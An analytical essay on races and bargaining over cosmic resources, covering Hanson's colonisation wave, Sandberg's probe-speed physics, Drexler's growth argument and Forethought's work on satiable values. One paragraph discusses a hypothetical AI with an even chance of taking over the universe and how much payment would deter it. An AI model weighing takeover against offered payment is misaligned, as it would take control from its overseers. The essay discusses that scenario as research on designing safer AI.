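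*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a comment in an online forum, argues that space colonisation is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to a zero-sum game. In a tragedy of the commons, each user of a shared resource takes too much because the others bear most of the cost. A commenter replied that this outcome is possible but unlikely, since the parties could probably negotiate their way out of it. But if they can gain by negotiating, the game is not zero-sum.

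Suppose two parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and whatever they use in the race comes out of the first. This is a Tullock contest for a prize of one galaxy, so each party uses up a quarter of a galaxy. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy on average, compared with a whole one if they had shared peacefully, so the race destroys a quarter of their combined resources.

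With a much larger prize, the two parties run out of resources to burn. If they competed for 100 galaxies, each would want to burn 25 but has only half of one, so they burn all they own and lose about 1 per cent of the total. For two equal parties, the loss from one round of racing peaks at a third of the total, when the prize is twice their combined holdings.

Repeated rounds can use up more. Suppose each new prize is twice what the parties hold at the time, and they treat every round as if it were the last. They burn everything they own each time, and eventually about half of all the matter they ever held has gone into the race.

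### Selection at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race with many rounds, set in a region of nearly empty space with scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed is any craft that can start a colony. It lands at an oasis and grows by consuming the resources there. After a while, the colony uses its accumulated resources to launch new seeds. Faster and sturdier seeds take more resources, and breakdowns, dust grains and cosmic rays destroy some seeds on the way.

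In Hanson's model, an oasis belongs to whoever's seed lands there first. He assumes that colonists cannot enforce claims to oases further ahead, because the leading seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and nobody could easily stop them.

Colonists don't have to want speed at the start for a race to develop. Hanson assumes only that their values vary or can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own. Suppose each colony at the leading edge founds two new colonies on average. One of them could launch its seeds a little earlier, when it has fewer resources, or aim them a little further away and lose more of them in flight. As long as it still founds at least one new colony on average, its line survives and pulls ahead, and its descendants become the new leading edge. This can repeat until no colony has any surplus left to trade for speed. Colonies then use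 everything they gain at one oasis to reach the next, and however many seeds each one launches, on average only one survives to settle a new oasis.

Colonists in this position will put a lot of resources into making their seeds sturdier. If the danger per light-year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the danger raises the odds to one in a million. A colony would be willing to use a million times the resources per seed for that improvement.

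Most colonists eventually fall behind the leading edge. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they spend their resources on catching up and build little that lasts. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would skip projects that yield returns slowly, such as collecting most of a star's light, so the race would leave large amounts of matter and energy unused. Hanson suggests that a wave of colonists could have passed our region long ago and left it looking as empty as it does now. A second, slower wave might use what the first one left.

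The model makes the strong assumptions that technology has stopped improving, that oases are evenly spread, and that the race lasts enough generations for the fastest settlers to take over the frontier. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's later plain-language account, adds the assumption that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in a single voyage. Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that all these assumptions together apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

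### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's argument by imagining two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time, near each other, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Although the Locusts devote no resources to happiness, Shulman argues that the two would do almost equally well, because the Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn to what they value.

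This plan requires the Eudaimonians' probes to carry one extra instruction, telling them what to do when the race is over. Any probe that can navigate, mine and build must already carry an enormous amount of data, so the instruction might add only a billionth to it. If this slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, which would affect the result far less than accidents along the way.

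The expansion of space limits any journey to some billions of light-years, so the race ends long before such a small difference in speed can decide it. Without that limit, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

Shulman also doubts that the Eudaimonians would turn into Locusts along the way. Hanson's selection effect requires values to vary between colonies, but probes can correct errors by comparing redundant copies of their instructions, so they are far less prone to mutation than living things. The reason to burn resources also fades as unclaimed territory runs out. Colonists in a galaxy settled early in the race can launch probes towards many others, while those at the edge of the reachable universe have nowhere left to send them. The Eudaimonians would stop burning matter well before that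 point.

Hanson accepted that a group could win a large share of the surviving resources in this way if it controlled much of the frontier to begin with. But he objected that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control, because the group must first compete as aggressively as everyone else and then stop at the right time. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

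Hanson's later account supports part of the reply. A line of colonists can leave a tiny fraction of its resources with settlers who stay far behind the frontier and still keep up at the front for a long time. Invading a developed oasis takes far more resources than it yields, so the settlers who stay can hold their ground. Competition therefore works only weakly against staying, and a region's long-run character depends on which colonists chose to stay.

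Shulman's argument is more convincing about who ends up with the resources than about how much of them is left. The Eudaimonians keep their share by racing as hard as the Locusts do, so they too burn matter early wherever that makes them usefully faster. Even if nobody wasted anything, an even split would give them only half of what they could have had alone.

Copying the Locusts also stops working if going faster uses up too much of the resources at stake. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines Locusts that burn each new galaxy as fast as they can to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Rivals who want a galaxy for some other purpose cannot do the same without destroying what they came for. If everyone wanted to use the galaxies, they would all prefer a slower race and could in principle agree to one. The Locusts have no reason to slow down,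 because they want to burn the galaxies. How serious this problem is depends on how much matter must be burned for a useful gain in speed, which is a question for physics.

### What speed costs

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates the cost of very fast settlement for a civilisation that can convert matter entirely into energy. Suppose it makes a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and uses the rest as fuel. Accelerating a probe of mass *m* takes (γ − 1)*mc*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light and γ is a number that equals 1 for a probe at rest and grows without limit as the probe approaches light speed. Setting the energy that the probes need equal to the energy in the fuel gives γ = 1/*f*, so the speed is

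*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

The table applies this formula to a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space and the fuel a probe needs to slow down.

| Share of matter made into probes | Fuel per kilogram of probe | Speed as a fraction of light speed | Travel time in millions of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 kg | 0.866 | 1,155 |
| 10% | 9 kg | 0.995 | 1,005 |
| 1% | 99 kg | 0.99995 | 1,000 |

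Increasing the fuel from 1 to 9 kilograms saves 150 million years, but the next 90 kilograms save only 5 million. Competitors may still add more fuel, because if the galaxy goes to whoever arrives first, a lead of a single year is enough, and a whole galaxy may be worth far more than the extra fuel.

Physical limits may end it instead, because burning more fuel to go faster gives no advantage once a probe has reached the highest speed it can survive. At these speeds a dust grain explodes on impact, and the thin gas between the stars acts like a beam of radiation that heats and damages the craft. Sandberg expects this radiation to become a problem for probes made of ordinary matter once γ reaches a few, or well over 90 per cent of light speed.

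The race also seems to use few resources compared with what it could win. A settler who wants to reach everything within range as early as possible would do best to send probes to the most distant places at nearly the speed of light and to nearer ones more slowly, so that all of them arrive together. About 27 per cent of the launch budget then goes into probes and 73 per cent into fuel. By Sandberg's figures, however, one solar system's worth of matter would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 96 per cent of light speed to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe.

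Even much faster launches would use only a small share of a galaxy. Sandberg considers a γ of 100 million, at which the faint radiation that fills space starts to create particles around the probe. A single solar system could supply the energy for a launch at a γ of 2, and a launch at the higher speed takes about 100 million times as much. The fuel would therefore come to at most 100 million solar systems, or about 1 per cent of a galaxy with 10 billion stars.

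When two groups race from the same place, the richer one normally wins, since it can send the same probes to the same destinations faster. The poorer group can concentrate on a few targets, but the richer group can do the same if it finds out, so both have a reason for secrecy. The poorer group can also win by waiting. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources launches at once and reaches a destination 200 light-years away after 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years if it also launched at once, but because the richer group left nearby resources unclaimed, the rival can gather them before launching and arrive after only 214. Gathering for less than 7 years doesn't help enough, and gathering for more than 40 gives the richer group too long a lead.

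Sandberg concludes that settling space at great speed need not waste significant resources, but he allows for two exceptions. In the first, the route is so dangerous that nearly every probe fails, and the number of probes a settler must send grows exponentially with distance. In the second, rivals have reached the maximum speed and can improve their chances only by sending more probes. This is again a Tullock contest, and it can use up any amount of matter.

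His calculations also leave out war. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled star, because its owners could destroy whatever the attackers came for. Carlsmith is less confident that defenders would have the advantage, and points out that without it, even peaceful settlers would need large arsenals. Sandberg warns that early conflicts could cause massive losses, because he thinks resources may be worth up to 10³⁰ times more to those who save them for the far future.

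*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on racing between galaxies, is much more pessimistic. It proposes that probes could gather matter and reproduce without ever stopping. To use that matter, a fast probe has to push much of it backwards, which makes it harder for anyone behind to use. The essay predicts that this race would burn a large proportion of the resources within reach, and perhaps most of them.

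Readers of the essay object that a probe must use a huge amount of energy to accelerate the matter it collects to its own speed, and that going faster than 99 per cent of light speed gains little. By Sandberg's formula, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes about three and a half times as much fuel and saves 9 million years on a journey of a billion light-years. The essay's author replies that probes on similar routes would still compete for that lead.

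Much of this disagreement is about how many rounds of launches there will be. If probes can fly directly to almost any galaxy, most places are settled once, and the launches use up a negligible part of the total resources. If a series of short hops beats long flights, and settlers can quickly turn whole stars into fuel, colonies everywhere keep finding new targets that are worth burning matter for. Sandberg's result is the better guide to how much a race for speed uses up, because it holds even for speeds far beyond what a probe could probably survive. It is much less reassuring about rivals who compete by numbers of probes or weapons.

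### Racing against the clock

Even a settler without rivals may feel a need to hurry, because stars burn unused and galaxies move out of reach. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

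Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of their value, while a disaster that prevents settlement loses all of it. If the resources provide a steady benefit for *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses *d*/*T* of the total. Removing a risk *p* of losing everything therefore justifies a delay of up to *pT* years. If *p* is one percentage point and *T* is a billion years, that is 10 million years. Bostrom puts the break-even delay at more than 10 million years.

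The yearly loss of reachable galaxies leads to a similar answer. About one part in 5 billion is lost each year, so launching a year earlier is worth an added risk of disaster of at most 1 in 5 billion. Waiting can even get settlers to their destination sooner if the delay allows faster probes. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one billionth of light speed makes up for launching a year later.

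Some parties have stronger reasons to hurry. A party that discounts future benefits by 3 per cent a year values the prize about 3 per cent less if it comes a year later, so it would accept about a 3 per cent risk of losing the prize to avoid that delay. Bostrom also considers the view that only people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, matter morally. On that view, speed could matter because people alive today can benefit from settling space only if technology arrives in time to keep them alive. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

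Rivals create a much stronger incentive to hurry, because a short lead can move a large part of the prize from one party to another. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of taking everything, and one could raise its chance to 60 per cent by taking fewer safety precautions. If it values resources linearly and places no value on its rival's success, it would accept up to a 17 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. It would then have a 60 per cent chance of winning in the 83 per cent of cases without a disaster, or about 50 per cent overall, the same as before. That risk is roughly 800 million times what would be worth taking to avoid losing the galaxies that a year's delay puts out of reach. If the rival also reduces its precautions to the same degree, the odds return to even, but both parties face the added risk.

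## Growth and diminishing returns

Diminishing returns make no difference to two racers who can only win everything or get nothing, since each wants the better chance of winning. Diminishing returns start to matter when a party could have a secure share instead. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes such a share much more attractive than a fight for a larger one, even though dividing the resources remains a zero-sum game.

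### Drexler's argument

Suppose A and B each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total stays at one unit, either can gain only at the other's expense. If it grows to 1.5 units, both can gain, but each still has good reason to fear the other. A could take 90 per cent of the new total and leave B with 0.15 units, less than a third of what B had before. If the total grows a thousandfold, B's remaining 10 per cent would be 100 units, or 200 times what it started with. B is better off with 10 per cent of the new total than it was before whenever the total grows more than fivefold.

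In a 2018 talk, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler points out that growth changes which kind of greed does the most harm. If the total grows to 1.5 units, B would rather A took all the growth than 90 per cent of the total, because B would keep its original half unit. If the total grows to 1,000 units, B would much prefer A to take 90 per cent, because that would leave B with 100 units.

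Drexler measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of resources counts equally. If 1,000 units are available, going from half a unit to 500 is about ten doublings. Taking 900 instead adds less than one more, and even 100 units would be worth more than seven and a half. Getting a reasonable share therefore matters much more than getting the largest one. Trying to grab more also provokes resistance. Drexler argues that, given the risk of losing, a party does better to aim for a division that the others consider reasonably fair, though not necessarily equal. In his illustration, billionaires keep their lead and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

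The argument applies to space even though the number of reachable galaxies doesn't grow, because the amount anyone holds could grow enormously. Humanity holds at most one solar system, and the reachable universe has roughly 10²² stars.

Growth affects today's decisions only if the people making them expect to see it. At 3.5 per cent a year, Drexler's figure for the world economy, thousandfold growth takes about 200 years. He expects AI to bring it within the period decision-makers plan for. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy could double every year or even every month once computers can run emulations of human brains. Ten doublings, slightly more than thousandfold growth, would then take between ten months and ten years.

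### How much risk a grab is worth

Counting doublings hides the fact that, under logarithmic value, growth doesn't reduce the absolute gain from a larger share. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total raises a party's payoff by ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1.5 units or 1,000.

Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that, on a logarithmic scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as large a gain as going from $100 million to $200 million. But he thinks that someone with $100,000 would care far more about doubling it than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person views it.

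A simpler explanation is that the logarithm is the wrong function for such a person. Let *r* be wealth in units of $100,000 and let its value be the bounded function *r*/(*r* + 1). Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds 0.167 to that value, while going from $100 million to $200 million adds only 0.0005. This explanation doesn't require the person's point of view to change. Economists also tend to estimate that extra income loses its value somewhat faster than a logarithm implies, although their estimates are based on ordinary incomes rather than thousandfold gains.

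Drexler's conclusion can hold even with logarithmic value, because growth increases what a failed grab would forfeit. Suppose the total is about to grow to *G* units. The parties can agree to take half each, or one of them can try to seize 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, that party misses out on the growth and keeps only the half unit it has now. Measured from its present payoff, let *S* be its gain from the agreed half and *T* its gain from a successful grab. If the grab fails with probability *q*, its expected gain is (1 − *q*)*T*, which is more than *S* only if

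*q* < 1 − *S*/*T*

If value is logarithmic, *S* is ln *G* and *T* is ln(1.8*G*). For 1.5-fold growth, *S* is 0.41 and *T* is 0.99, so the party should attempt the grab if the risk of failure is below 59 per cent. For thousandfold growth, they are 6.91 and 7.50, and the limit drops to 8 per cent. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of failure for four value functions.

| Value of *r* units | 1.5-fold growth | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
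|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *r* | 71% | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| Square root: √*r* | 65% | 33% | 26% | 25% |
| Logarithmic: ln *r* | 59% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Bounded: *r*/(*r* + 1) | 61% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

With no growth, the limit would be 100 per cent in every row. The agreed half would then be no better than what the party keeps if it fails, so the grab would be worthwhile if it had any chance of success.

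Growth somewhat affects even a party with linear value, because the party now has something to lose if it fails. But almost all of this effect has occurred by the time the total has grown tenfold. After that, the half unit the party started with is negligible compared with either share, and the highest risk of failure it will accept stays at about 44 per cent. It will therefore fight for 90 per cent of the universe if its chance of winning is better than 56 per cent.

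Each time a party with bounded value grows tenfold, the risk it can accept for further growth becomes about ten times smaller. With logarithmic value, an intermediate case, the acceptable risk also keeps falling, but so slowly that it would still be about 1 per cent after growth from one solar system to 10²² solar systems.

Expectations matter as much as growth itself. A party with logarithmic value will accept more than seven times as much risk when it expects 1.5-fold growth as when it expects thousandfold growth. This is why Drexler wants governments to understand in advance how large the growth could be. In the talk, he complains that policymakers find credible none of the technologies he considers physically realistic.

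### What failure costs

These limits assume that a failed grab forfeits all the growth. If the loser still ends up with 10 per cent of the larger total, the highest acceptable risk under logarithmic value is 27 per cent whether the total grows 1.5-fold or a millionfold, because growth multiplies every outcome by the same factor. With the bounded formula and thousandfold growth, the limit rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. For parties with logarithmic value, then, growth discourages a grab only if the struggle could prevent the growth or exclude the loser from it. Drexler has losses of this kind in mind when he mentions global destruction.

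It also matters whether the parties decide once or many times. Drexler stresses that his argument is about a single decision covering the whole expansion, and that a series of small decisions is different. Suppose the same growth arrives as ten separate doublings and the parties look only one doubling ahead. Each failed grab forfeits one doubling rather than ten, and the limit under logarithmic value is 46 per cent each time instead of 8 per cent. Parties who would never fight over the whole expansion at once might therefore fight over a single doubling.

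The agreed half may not be safe either. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agreement collapses and leaves a party with only its original half unit. After thousandfold growth, this possibility raises the acceptable risk of a failed grab from 8 to 17 per cent under logarithmic value, and from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent under the bounded formula. The party with bounded value picks whichever course is less likely to fail, almost regardless of how much it stands to win, so it will attack if it thinks its rival is more likely to break the agreement than to defeat a surprise attack.

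The same condition appears in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to have diminishing returns in resources. In one example, an AI has an even chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it from trying. If its payoff from *w* dollars is instead 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), $100 gives it 63 per cent of its maximum payoff. An offer of about $394 is enough, even if the AI sees only a 51 per cent chance that people will pay. But if it thought payment less likely than a successful takeover, no sum would be enough.

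Drexler's answer to unsafe agreements is better defence. He believes that effective, purely defensive systems would let each side protect itself without threatening the other, so a party could be secure even if others held far more resources. He gives few details and says the question needs more work. He acknowledges that the desire for power over other people would remain a problem, however abundant resources became.

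### Whose wants are satiable

Much therefore depends on how many parties can get nearly everything they want from a small part of the total. Bostrom and colleagues call such parties' values resource-satiable. They calculate that, for the population of 2018, the world economy would have to grow between 50-fold and 75-fold, or about six doublings, before 5 per cent of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A state rich enough to lift the whole world out of poverty with 0.1 per cent of its income would have little reason to refuse. It might not matter much whether it gave 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something.

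Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about weak preferences. In their example, a planner cares mostly about providing people with cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, this planner permits factory farming. As society gets richer, the cost of banning it matters less, until even a slight concern for animals is enough to justify a ban. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never reach that point. They conclude that in a very rich world it is more important to keep generosity from being zero than to raise its average level. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

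In both examples, people object to the values only because of the resources they use. Abundance helps much less when the values themselves conflict. Forethought mentions environmentalist views on which most of the accessible universe should remain an eternal nature preserve. No amount of growth will reconcile such a view with a rival's plan to settle those galaxies.

Many personal wants seem satiable. Drexler adds that much of what people will want is information, which any number of people can use at once. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people have diminishing returns in power as well as wealth, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. Forethought suggests that diminishing returns explain much of why people so rarely try to take over the world. But some people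 do try, and the leaders of a contest for space may be unusually ambitious.

People's wants are limited partly because their time is. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on advanced AI, notes that returns may diminish less in future if resources can provide more time rather than entertainments nobody has time for. A person who expects to live for 80 years has little use for a second galaxy, but one who could live for as long as the energy lasted might want it very much. Bostrom and colleagues also expect that life extension would make more people patient enough to care about benefits extremely far in the future.

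Even a party whose value has a ceiling may behave as if it had none. The bounded formula in the table reaches half its ceiling at one unit, which is everything the two parties hold today. If it took 1,000 units to reach half, the acceptable risk at thousandfold growth would be 30 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it took a million units, the acceptable risk would be 44 per cent, the same as for linear value.

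This applies to some altruists too. Some think there is a limit to how good the universe as a whole could be. Forethought points out that the universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations beyond our reach, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. For changes that small, these altruists' value is effectively linear. An altruist could instead put the limit on the difference that humanity makes, which would bring the limit closer, but Forethought finds serious problems with such views.

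### The wants that remain

The main objection to relying on satiable wants is that most parties have more than one kind of want. As growth satisfies some wants, it frees resources for others, until nearly all spending goes to the wants whose returns diminish most slowly. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill develop this point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), beginning with a hopeful version. People usually care about both themselves and others, and returns to self-interested spending diminish faster. Someone who becomes rich enough should therefore spend almost everything on altruism, even if their altruism is weak.

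Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of space, most of those resources will go to the desires whose returns diminish most slowly. But they see no guarantee that these desires will be altruistic. A person might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake, or build ever more shrines to themselves. The desire to have more than a rival, and ideological aims that have little to do with anyone's good, could be just as hard to satisfy.

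A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* represents such preferences as *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is spending on wants with diminishing returns and *y* is spending on wants with linear value. The essay applies the formula to self-interest and altruism, but it also fits comfort and shrines. Suppose a party's payoff is ln *x* + *y*/100, with *x* spent on comfort and *y* on shrines. When the party has only half a unit of resources, spending slightly more on comfort is worth 200 times as much as spending the same amount on shrines, so it builds none. As the party gets richer, extra comfort becomes less valuable, and once it spends 100 units on comfort, the two are equally worthwhile. It spends everything beyond that on shrines, so it values additional resources linearly from then on.

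The next table repeats the earlier calculation for this party and for one that wants only comfort. It shows the highest risk of failure at which trying to seize 90 per cent is better for each party than agreeing to take half.

| Growth in the total | Comfort only | Comfort and shrines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 59% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 20% |
| 100-fold | 11% | 11% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 30% |
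| 10,000-fold | 6% | 42% |

At first, growth makes both parties equally cautious. Once the second party is rich enough to start building shrines, more growth makes it bolder, until it accepts almost as much risk as a party that has always valued resources linearly. A weaker taste for shrines would only delay this. If the party valued shrines a million times less, it would start building them at 100 million units instead of 100, which is still a tiny fraction of what it could gain from settling space.

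This is a serious problem for Drexler's argument when the prize is the whole reachable universe. His thousandfold growth might satisfy ordinary wants without making linear ones important, but growth by a factor of 10²² would probably make any linear want important, however weak it was. The argument is therefore stronger for competition over the solar system's wealth than over distant galaxies, where the satiable parties have little reason to compete.

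There is little evidence about how people's spending changes as they get very rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, that would earn them $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent. Within rich countries, wealthier people may give a smaller proportion than others. This suggests that people who get richer won't automatically spend most of their further wealth on altruism.

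The figure is rough, however. The total in the essay's footnotes is based on the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would have given $40 billion to $50 billion if they gave at the same rate as the rest. According to the footnotes, billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. Whether billionaires are mostly selfish therefore depends a good deal on what they or their heirs eventually do with their savings. Bostrom and colleagues put the average giving rate of the ten richest Americans at about 10 per cent.

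Saving could also shift resources towards people with linear or nearly linear wants. Someone who cares about the distant future as much as the present has more reason to invest than someone who wants to enjoy their wealth now. If two groups start out equally rich and earn 5 per cent a year, and one saves all of its income while the other spends half, the first will be about 120 times as rich after 200 years. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the savers could equally be altruists, patient egoists or followers of a misguided ideology. They add that this shift may not have time to happen if people make the main decisions about space soon.

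Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with near-linear wants as in the whole population. If one person in 100 were an altruist of the relevant kind, about one in ten of the people who still wanted more after satisfying their other wants would be one too. The other nine would want the same galaxies for other purposes.

The timing of an agreement matters for parties with mixed wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people who bargain while still fairly poor can get most of what they want from the goods with steeply diminishing returns. Once they are rich, they already have those goods, and only the linear wants are left to bargain over. In the example with comfort and shrines, a party that holds half a unit and expects half of 1,000 will risk that share for 90 per cent only if the chance of failure is below 30 per cent. If the parties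 wait until each holds 50 units, and the total is still about to grow to 1,000, the limit rises to 46 per cent, because a party that fails would still have most of the comfort it wants.

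## Shared value and rivalry

A party may care what happens to the resources it doesn't get. If a rival wins a galaxy, the party might be glad to see it filled with flourishing people, or it might think the galaxy better left empty. Shared value is the worth, by one party's standards, of what another party does with the resources it gets.

The weight *w*, used earlier for resources in alien hands, can measure it for any rival. If A holds *x* units and B holds *y*, A's payoff is

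*x* + *wy*

and B's is *y* + *wx*. A party with *w* = 1 doesn't mind who holds a galaxy. For a party with *w* = −1, each unit its rival gains is as bad as losing a unit of its own.

### What shared value changes

Valuing a rival's success does not by itself end a conflict over a fixed stock. If the parties divide 100 units, B holds 100 − *x*, and A's payoff becomes

*x* + *w*(100 − *x*) = 100*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*

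The two payoffs add up to 100(1 + *w*) in every division, so the game is zero-sum for every *w* below 1. The amount in dispute is a fraction 1 − *w* of the total, so it shrinks as *w* rises. With *w* at 0.9, A's payoff is 100 if it gets everything and 90 if it gets nothing. That difference of 10 is enough to make A want every galaxy it can get. A ranks all divisions, and all coin tosses between them, exactly as it would if it cared nothing for B.

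If A thinks B would use the resources better than A would, A's *w* is above 1 and A wants B to have everything. They then have nothing to dispute, unless B thinks A would use the resources better.

Shared value matters much more when competing can reduce the total. Suppose A can take 10 units from B by burning some of its own. If *w* is 0, A will burn up to 10 units to take them. If *w* is 0.9, moving 10 units from B to A is worth only 1 unit to A, so A will burn no more than 1.

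The table shows the effect on two earlier examples. The first is the Tullock contest between two parties for a prize of 100 units. The second is the choice of how much risk of disaster to accept to raise the chance of taking everything from 50 to 60 per cent. In the contest, a party that loses forgoes only 1 − *w* of the prize's value, so each party spends 25(1 − *w*).

| *w* | Amount in dispute | Total spent in the contest | Highest acceptable risk of disaster |
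|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 6% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 17% |
| −0.5 | 150 | 75 | 38% |
| −1 | 200 | 100 | Anything short of certainty |

The weight *w* is how much each party values the other's success relative to its own. Two parties with *w* at 0.9 waste a tenth as much on fighting over a prize as two that are indifferent to each other's success. If *w* is −1, they spend the prize's whole value on the fight. Models of races to build AI use a related measure called enmity, which rises as *w* falls and equals 1 − *w* when a disaster leaves both parties with nothing.

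How high *w* is between two groups may depend on how far ahead they look. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, which help with nearly any aim, so most people today would see considerable value in a future run by foreigners. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to weaken as technology improves. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who values the satisfaction of desires might see almost nothing good in it.

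Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, and each might then see little value in the other's galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely if there are objective moral truths to find, although people who found them might not want to act on them.

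### Uses that serve two value systems

Two parties that see no value in each other's favourite projects may still both value a third use of the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. In their example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. The groups could create a single society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing the resources.

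Suppose two parties each hold 50 units of resources. A unit put to one party's own best use is worth 1 to that party and nothing to the other, while a unit put to the hybrid use is worth *h* to each. Each party gets 50 if they use their halves separately and 100*h* if they pool everything for the hybrid use, so pooling is better for both whenever *h* is more than one half. If *h* is 0.9, each gets 90, almost as much as the 100 it would get from owning everything.

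If the parties already value each other's projects, the hybrid has to score higher to beat separate halves. Separate halves are then worth 50(1 + *w*) to each party, so at *w* = 0.5 the hybrid has to score more than 0.75.

When holdings are unequal, the parties may need to pool only part of the stock. Suppose A holds 90 units, B holds 10 and *h* is 0.8. Pooling everything would give each a payoff of 80, which is worse than 90 for A. If they instead put 20 units to the hybrid use and left the other 80 to A, A's payoff would rise to 96 and B's to 16. Some deal that benefits both exists whenever *h* is above one half, however unequal the holdings, so the contest is then not zero-sum even if both parties have linear value and the stock is fixed.

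People with similar views can gain less from such deals than people with different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods in one act, so any shared use splits the time between them, and *h* is at most about one half. Annie and Claudia might do much better, since believers could worship on a planet they otherwise left wild.

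A lucky fact about technology can also create a hybrid. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one party that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. The paperclip party has twice as much power, so a compromise in proportion to power would give it two thirds of the resources. Suppose staples can be designed with room for paperclips inside. The staple party can then offer to fill its staples in return for more than a third of the resources. If a unit of resources spent on filled staples yields half as many paperclips as a unit spent on paperclips alone, both parties would gain as long as the staple party's share is between one third and two thirds.

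### Trade over place, time and risk

Parties can also gain by exchanging resources that they value differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia and leave all other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians. In MacAskill's summary of the essay, environmentalists keep only Earth, and utilitarians again take the distant galaxies.

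An invented example shows how much both groups can gain from such a trade. Suppose each group has 100 points to divide among all galaxies. The majority assigns 90 to the Milky Way and 10 to the rest combined, while the utilitarians value every galaxy equally. If each group gets half of every galaxy, each has a payoff of 50. If the majority instead keeps the Milky Way and gives up the rest, its payoff is 90. The utilitarians then get all but one of 20 billion galaxies, so their payoff is almost exactly 100. Each group's payoff is linear in its share of each galaxy, so the gain comes entirely from their different preferences about location.

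If there were more groups, they could divide space into layers, with the most local wants nearest the Earth and the most expansive ones furthest away. This works only if the inner groups don't mind what happens further out. It also fails where two groups want the same place. Some religious Jews hope to rebuild the Temple on the hill in Jerusalem where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands, and perhaps no number of galaxies would compensate either side for giving up the site. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to give it up in exchange for something else sacred.

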